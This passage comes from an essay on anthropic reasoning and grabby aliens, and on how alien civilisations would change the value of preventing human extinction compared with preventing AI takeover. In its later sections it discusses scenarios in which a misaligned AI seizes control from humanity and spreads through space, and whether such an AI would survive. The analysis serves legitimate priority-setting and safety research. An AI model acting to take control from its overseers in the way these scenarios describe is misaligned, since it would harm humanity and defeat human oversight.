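| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, among all intelligent civilisations | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The SIA and SSA rows are probabilities, while the ADT rows are weights for decisions. Changing the prior hardly affects the top half of the table and has a moderate effect on the bottom half, but moving from one half to the other changes the answer completely. The two ADT users agree on all the facts and on the decision theory, and differ only in whether they care about total or average wellbeing. An average utilitarian has most influence if nobody else is out there, because a lone civilisation determines the average wellbeing in its universe, while one among thousands barely affects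 it.

Under SSA, the estimate also depends on how long planets stay habitable. Red dwarfs can shine for trillions of years. If their planets are habitable for most of that time, the great majority of civilisations should arise long after ours, which makes us strangely early. The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues argued in 2021 that expanding civilisations explain this, because they will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. Cook finds that an SSA user should usually prefer a simpler explanation, that planets of red dwarfs don't produce civilisations. But when Cook spread the priors evenly and assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the probability of being alone fell to 59%, or to 40% if the only evidence was that we don't live inside a grabby civilisation's territory.

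Cook's sample worlds also support Shulman's remark about overlap. In one world that SIA strongly favours, only 2.5% of civilisations become grabby, and ours would get about 0.1% of the space that light leaving Earth could ever reach. In another, which matters greatly to a total utilitarian using ADT, 90% become grabby, but they are much rarer, and ours would get about half of the space it could have taken without competitors. ADT gives extra weight to worlds where each of our copies has a lot of room.

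Interactions between civilisations could change these weights again. In Cook's simple models, an average utilitarian who expects very beneficial trade with aliens should act as if aliens exist, while a total utilitarian who thinks war is likely enough should act as if they don't.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The estimate depends so much on the anthropic theory that the case against SIA matters more than any detail of planet formation. The best-known objection is Bostrom's thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They plan an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely. If the experiment then favours the theory with fewer observers by a million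 to one, the philosopher will still consider the other theory a million times as likely.

*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies this reasoning to a real scientific question. It argues that if life can spread between stars, the universe will contain about a billion times as many civilisations, so we probably live in a universe where it does. Few biologists would accept this argument in place of observational evidence.

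One reply is that, under SIA, our existence is evidence like any other observation. If you had picked a planet in advance and then found life on it, you would conclude that life is more common than you had thought. Finnveden says that updating on life on Earth works the same way, but critics answer that nobody picked Earth in advance.

Defenders of SIA also point out that SSA can be just as presumptuous. SSA supports the doomsday argument, according to which humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise we would be unusually early among all the humans who ever live. This conclusion requires no evidence about asteroids, weapons or any other specific danger. SIA cancels it, because a longer human future also means more people you might have been. In the coin toss with the numbered rooms, a low room number plays the same role as an early birth.

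Unlike the philosopher, a total consequentialist who uses ADT can think the two theories are equally likely, but will still bet heavily on the populous one, because if it is true, a trillion times as many people collect the winnings. This position is easier to defend, since it doesn't require claiming to know physics by reasoning alone. But anyone who finds the philosopher's bets absurd will find these equally absurd.

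In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a rule that removes the preference for large populations. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person at random from all observers. If civilisations like ours and all others become twice as common, the first probability doubles and the second halves, so your existence no longer tells you how common they are. With Finnveden's prior, you would then expect to have no neighbours. But Brewer and colleagues prefer their rule partly because they find the SIA-like conclusions inappropriate, so the rule gives little independent reason to reject them. The rule is also about belief, so someone using ADT could accept it and still count the effects of every copy's choice.

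### What if the universe is infinite?

All these calculations compare numbers of copies, which only makes sense if the numbers are finite. Space appears to be flat or nearly flat, so it may well go on forever. In that case, every value of f above zero gives infinitely many copies of us, and we can't say that one value gives ten thousand times as many as another. SIA has the further problem that anyone who gives an infinite universe even a tiny chance must become certain of it.

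Cook gets around this, much as Finnveden does, by considering a very large but finite region. Cook then compares the number of copies per volume the size of the observable universe. Counting by volume seems natural and preserves all the ratios, but the theories themselves don't require it. With infinitely many copies, a different way of grouping them could give a different ratio.

Total consequentialism has a similar problem. If the universe already contains infinite good, filling another galaxy with happy people does not increase the total, so a total consequentialist has no reason to prefer one action to another. Cook notes that some proposed solutions abandon maximising the total and look more like averaging, which would lead someone using ADT to act as if we are probably alone.

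## Does it lower the value of preventing an AI catastrophe?

If alien civilisations would eventually settle 64% of the galaxies that we would have reached first, human extinction may waste less of the universe than it seems. How much less depends on what those civilisations would do there. A catastrophe caused by AI could be different, because the AI might settle the galaxies itself and keep everyone else out.

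### What crowding does to the value of survival

Finnveden writes the expected value of the far future as

s × p × (v − q × a)

Here s is the volume of space that Earth-originating life is likely to get, p is the probability that it survives long enough to get it, and v is the value it would produce per unit of volume. The displacement fraction is q, and a is the value that other civilisations would produce per unit of volume. The space yields s × v if we spread and s × q × a if we don't, so our survival adds only the difference. As a total consequentialist, Finnveden values each additional galaxy as much as the first.

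Crowding makes s about 20 times smaller, since we would be first to only 5% of reachable space. This lowers the value of all work on the far future equally, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind of such work to another. It could favour helping people alive today. But estimates of the size of the future already differ by tens of orders of magnitude, and Finnveden thinks another factor of 20 changes little.

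Displacement affects some kinds of work more than others. Work against pandemics or nuclear war mainly raises p, and if a is positive, part of what we would produce replaces what aliens would have produced. Work that makes the future better if we survive raises v. A gain in v is worth s × p whatever q is, because it improves space we would hold anyway.

Finnveden counts AI alignment as work on v. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would probably spread through space after taking control from humanity. Something from Earth would still claim the galaxies, so p would hardly change, but the AI would use them for its own purposes. Aliens who could have claimed that space if a pandemic had wiped us out would find it occupied.

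The table shows the loss for each galaxy we would have reached first, if q is 0.64 and our use of a galaxy is worth 1. The last column is for an AI that expands as far as we would have and produces nothing of value.

| Value of aliens' use of a galaxy | Loss if nothing from Earth spreads | Loss if a misaligned AI spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as ours) | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
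| −1 (as harmful as ours is good) | 1.64 | 1 |

Preventing extinction is therefore worth 36% as much as it would be in an otherwise empty universe if aliens are as valuable as we are, and 164% as much if they do as much harm as we do good. In the second case, extinction is worse than an AI catastrophe, because the AI would keep the aliens out.

Some people expect any spread of intelligent life to do more harm than good, so for them both v and a are negative. They could still favour our survival if aliens would be sufficiently worse than us, and Finnveden puts the threshold at 1.4 times as bad. The threshold is 1/q, so his figure fits the rounded q of 0.7, while a q of 0.64 gives 1.56.

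Few real projects raise only p. A pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people is much more likely than one that kills everyone, and it could leave the survivors with worse values or a more reckless race to build AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, roughly estimate that preventing such disasters has half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. This benefit mostly concerns v, so displacement doesn't reduce it. If aliens are as good as we are, and preventing extinction is worth 1 before displacement is counted, the combined value of the work falls from 1.5 to 0.86. That is a discount of 43%, compared with 64% for preventing extinction alone.

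### When a takeover is worse than extinction

The EA Forum thread *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* discusses the same contrast. Its opening post argues that we should put more effort into preventing catastrophes that would also block aliens, such as a rogue AI, than those that would leave space open to them. One commenter used Finnveden's rounded figures of 70% and 30% to calculate that preventing such an AI is about three times as good as preventing extinction.

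That calculation assumes that aliens would use space as well as humans would, that the AI's use of it would be no better or worse than leaving it empty, and that whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it. The ratio also compares equal reductions in probability, but one risk may be much harder to reduce by a percentage point than the other.

The assumption about the AI could be wrong in either direction. If aliens are as good as we are, a takeover is worse than extinction only when the AI's use of a galaxy is worth less than 0.64, the galaxy's average worth if we left it to others. An AI with some concern for other minds might exceed that. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that an AI could create vast numbers of digital minds as tools and not care about their welfare. If those minds suffered, the loss would be greater than 1.

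Another participant in the thread thought the argument might hold even if alien values were very different from ours. If agents across a large universe reason in similar ways, our decision to leave resources for strangers is evidence that strangers elsewhere are leaving resources for those who share our values. This idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, relies on linked choices as ADT does, but extends them to agents who want different things.

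The most damaging reply was that many AI catastrophes might not produce an expanding AI. In the classic scenario, a single superintelligent system kills everyone and then spreads to gather resources. In other scenarios, humanity gradually loses control to many systems, and it is hard to tell whether anything would leave the solar system. The commenter would not put more than 90% credence in any particular feature of a world after such a catastrophe.

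There are more specific reasons to doubt that the AI would spread. In a 2025 series of posts on these questions, Maxime Riché notes that it is easier for an AI to destroy humanity than to do so and survive. AI may be able to do the intellectual work for an attack before robots can keep power stations and chip factories running. Developers may also train AI systems not to care about their own survival or the distant future, and some of that training could persist even in a system that turns against them.

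Suppose that aliens are as good as we are and the AI's future is worthless. If the AI expands, we lose the full value of the space we would have had, which we count as 1. If it kills us and then stays at home or breaks down, aliens eventually take 64% of that space, so the loss is 0.36, the same as for any other extinction. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected loss is 0.68. Preventing the takeover is then worth about 1.9 times as much as preventing an extinction that leaves nothing behind, compared with nearly three times if the AI were certain to expand.

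Displacement therefore lowers the value of preventing an AI catastrophe only to the extent that the AI would fail to spread.

### Riché's case for caring less about survival

Riché's series, which begins with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, takes the argument much further than Finnveden did. According to Riché, earlier writers had only touched on the implications, among them the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord in 2023, Jim Buhler in 2023 and Magnus Vinding in 2024.

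The series splits the question into two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that if we never spread into space, other civilisations would claim most of the resources we would have claimed. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that they would produce about as much value from those resources as we would. If both are true, it matters little whether humanity ever settles space. Riché calls this the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis.

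Riché puts the share that others would recover at 64% on Finnveden's model and 84% on Cook's. The first figure is Finnveden's q, and Riché got the second by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs. Both figures depend on giving extra weight to worlds with many copies of us. For someone who counts only what their own act directly causes, the share is below 50% on Cook's model and below 1% on Finnveden's.

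Riché suggests that someone unsure which of the two approaches is right should still act on the one that counts copies, because far more is at stake if that one is right. This argument is similar to the presumptuous philosopher's bet, and anyone who refused that bet has the same reason to reject Riché's suggestion.

Many stars would burn out before latecomers arrived, which Riché guesses would lower the 84% to about 79%. But Earth may stay habitable for another billion years or more, long enough for a different species to build a civilisation after us. Such a civilisation might claim much of the space we would have claimed, even in a universe with no aliens.

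Riché multiplies the 84% by 0.9, a deliberately cautious guess at the value of other civilisations relative to ours. This lowers the long-term value of preventing extinction by about 75%. But Riché's 80% range for that relative value runs from 0.25 to 2. At 0.25, the reduction would be only 21%, while at 2, other civilisations would do so much better than us that our spreading into space would be a net loss.

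Riché then compares several kinds of work in a simple model. In its more optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50% chance of building an aligned AI, which would certainly spread into space. A misaligned AI would have a 50% chance of spreading and would produce nothing of value. The table applies Riché's formulas to that scenario. Each entry is the gain from an equal change in probability, on a scale where an aligned future in space is worth 1.

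| What the work does | If nobody would replace us | If others would recover 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Makes it more likely that something from Earth spreads | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Makes a misaligned AI less likely to spread | 0 | 0.50 |
| Makes whatever spreads more likely to be aligned | 1 | 1 |

The first row starts at 0.67 because the misaligned AI takes the space in a third of the futures in which something spreads. When others could have used that space, those futures count as losses, which removes 0.50 of the gain.

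Riché concludes that people concerned with the long term should give less priority to nuclear and biological extinction risks, though protecting people alive today is still a reason to reduce them. They should judge AI safety work by whether it makes any Earth-originating civilisation more likely to be aligned, not by whether it makes one more likely to exist. The middle row also becomes worth pursuing. For example, developers could train early AI systems to prefer not to colonise space, then remove that preference once they were sure the systems would accept correction.

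Taken to an extreme, this reasoning could count against some safety work. Methods for controlling weak misaligned systems might stop an AI that would have killed everyone and then failed to survive, but a more capable one might later take over and spread through space. Riché calls such a reversal unlikely, and it would require great confidence in the value of aliens. The simple comparison also leaves out the time that controlling a system gives people to work on alignment.

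### Would aliens put the galaxies to good use?

Everything above depends heavily on a, and nobody has direct evidence about it. Riché's main argument for similarity is that we know so little about how a civilisation's origins affect what it does billions of years later that we should expect roughly the same from all of them. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* collects arguments on both sides without endorsing them. Humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth, which may mean that we are also unusually compassionate among civilisations. But humans are also likely to overrate themselves.

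Brauner and Grosse-Holz think we should prefer our own descendants, because the values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend in part on human culture and the structure of human brains, and a civilisation descended from us should share more of them. They also give a reason to expect *a* to be positive: powerful agents may care about things that we value or about things that leave us indifferent, but they are very unlikely to want exactly what we consider bad. Together these arguments put *a* between zero and *v*, where preventing extinction keeps between 36% and 100% of its value.

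Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, is much less hopeful about aliens. In a 2022 essay he guessed that a future run by aliens would be better than an empty universe, but orders of magnitude worse than one run by humans who never even built superintelligence. If "orders of magnitude" means a factor of 100, a is 0.01 and displacement lowers the value of preventing extinction by less than 1%. Soares expects misaligned AI to do worse still, because evolved minds should have more in common with ours than minds produced by current training methods. But if a is only 0.01, extinction and takeover are almost equally bad. Takeover can be three times as bad as extinction only if aliens are nearly as good as humans.

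He also gave some numbers, which he described as off the cuff. If humans never build superintelligence, he gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually take over our region of space, 30% that an AI that escaped alien control does, and 20% that we keep it. Across these three cases, his odds imply a 39% chance of a pretty good outcome or better, 58% of one he calls "meh", and 3% of a dystopia.

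The alien-built AIs could also lower a in Finnveden's formula. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If those AIs spread as widely as the other civilisations and produce nothing of value, then a can be at most two thirds of what a successful alien civilisation would produce. Even if successful alien civilisations produce as much value as a good human future, the loss from our extinction rises from 0.36 to 0.57.

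Doubts about whether aliens are conscious could lower a further. An astrobiologist who replied to Riché argued that aliens might behave in complex ways without having any experiences, and that we should act as if we are the only conscious life until somebody proves otherwise. Riché answered that the adjustment for this might not be very large. Soares puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient at only 1 to 2 or 1 to 3, and gives perhaps a one-in-four chance that his picture of consciousness is badly mistaken. If only sentient civilisations count, those odds suggest an a of around 0.3, and the loss from extinction would be 0.81. But Soares thinks we might, on reflection, value a strange and complicated alien culture even if nobody in it feels anything.

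The same astrobiologist objected to basing decisions about large donations on such speculative estimates at all. Another commenter replied that uncertainty doesn't justify setting the effect of aliens to zero. If we have no idea how alien futures compare with ours, we can't say whether reducing extinction risk is good or bad overall. Riché treats the same ignorance as support for the view that the two are similar. That follows only if every way aliens might be worse is matched by an equally likely way they might be better. Our values depend on human biology and culture, which is a reason to think the possibilities aren't balanced in this way.

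Another objection is that we can influence the human future but not an alien one. Riché answered that the hypothesis concerns how much value civilisations produce on average, not how much anyone can change it. In the formula, if we expect to raise v from 1 to 1.5 while a stays at 1, survival is worth 0.86 per galaxy instead of 0.36. But aliens presumably have reformers too, and if they also raise a to 1.5, survival is worth 0.54 and the discount is back to 64%.

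### Fighting and trading at the frontier

The argument so far assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If a later arrival could seize it, an expanding AI might not keep aliens out for long, and an AI takeover could be no worse than extinction. Soares considers this unlikely. By the time two civilisations met, both would have had hundreds of millions of years to develop their technology, and he doubts that either could destroy a rival that holds many galaxies without using a lot of resources. He expects them to get more of what they want by bargaining. Finnveden also mentions Anders Sandberg's idea that defenders could destroy everything of value before an attacker captured it, leaving no reason to attack.

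Phil Torres, who writes about existential risk, is more worried. He has suggested that civilisations would attack their neighbours for fear of being attacked first. If conflict is likely and very harmful, our expansion would do harm that the formula leaves out. Finnveden estimates that we and one other civilisation would both try to claim about 1.7% of reachable space, which the other civilisation would have claimed alone if we had stayed at home. That is more than a third as much space as we would reach first.

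Trade with other civilisations could be worth more than the territory. If one of them ran experiments on minds without caring how much those minds suffered, we could offer it something in exchange for using some equivalent of anaesthetic. Such deals could affect the 95% of reachable space that we would never own.

Cook considers this the main practical use of his results for the Center on Long-Term Risk. We probably won't see another expanding civilisation for hundreds of millions of years, so most preparations can wait for successors who will understand the problem much better. The design of advanced AI may be an exception. If humanity hands control to an AI whose values, way of making decisions or binding commitments can never be changed, those features will still govern how it behaves when it meets other civilisations. For instance, an AI that shares our goals but commits to carrying out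 threats could start a war that neither side wants.
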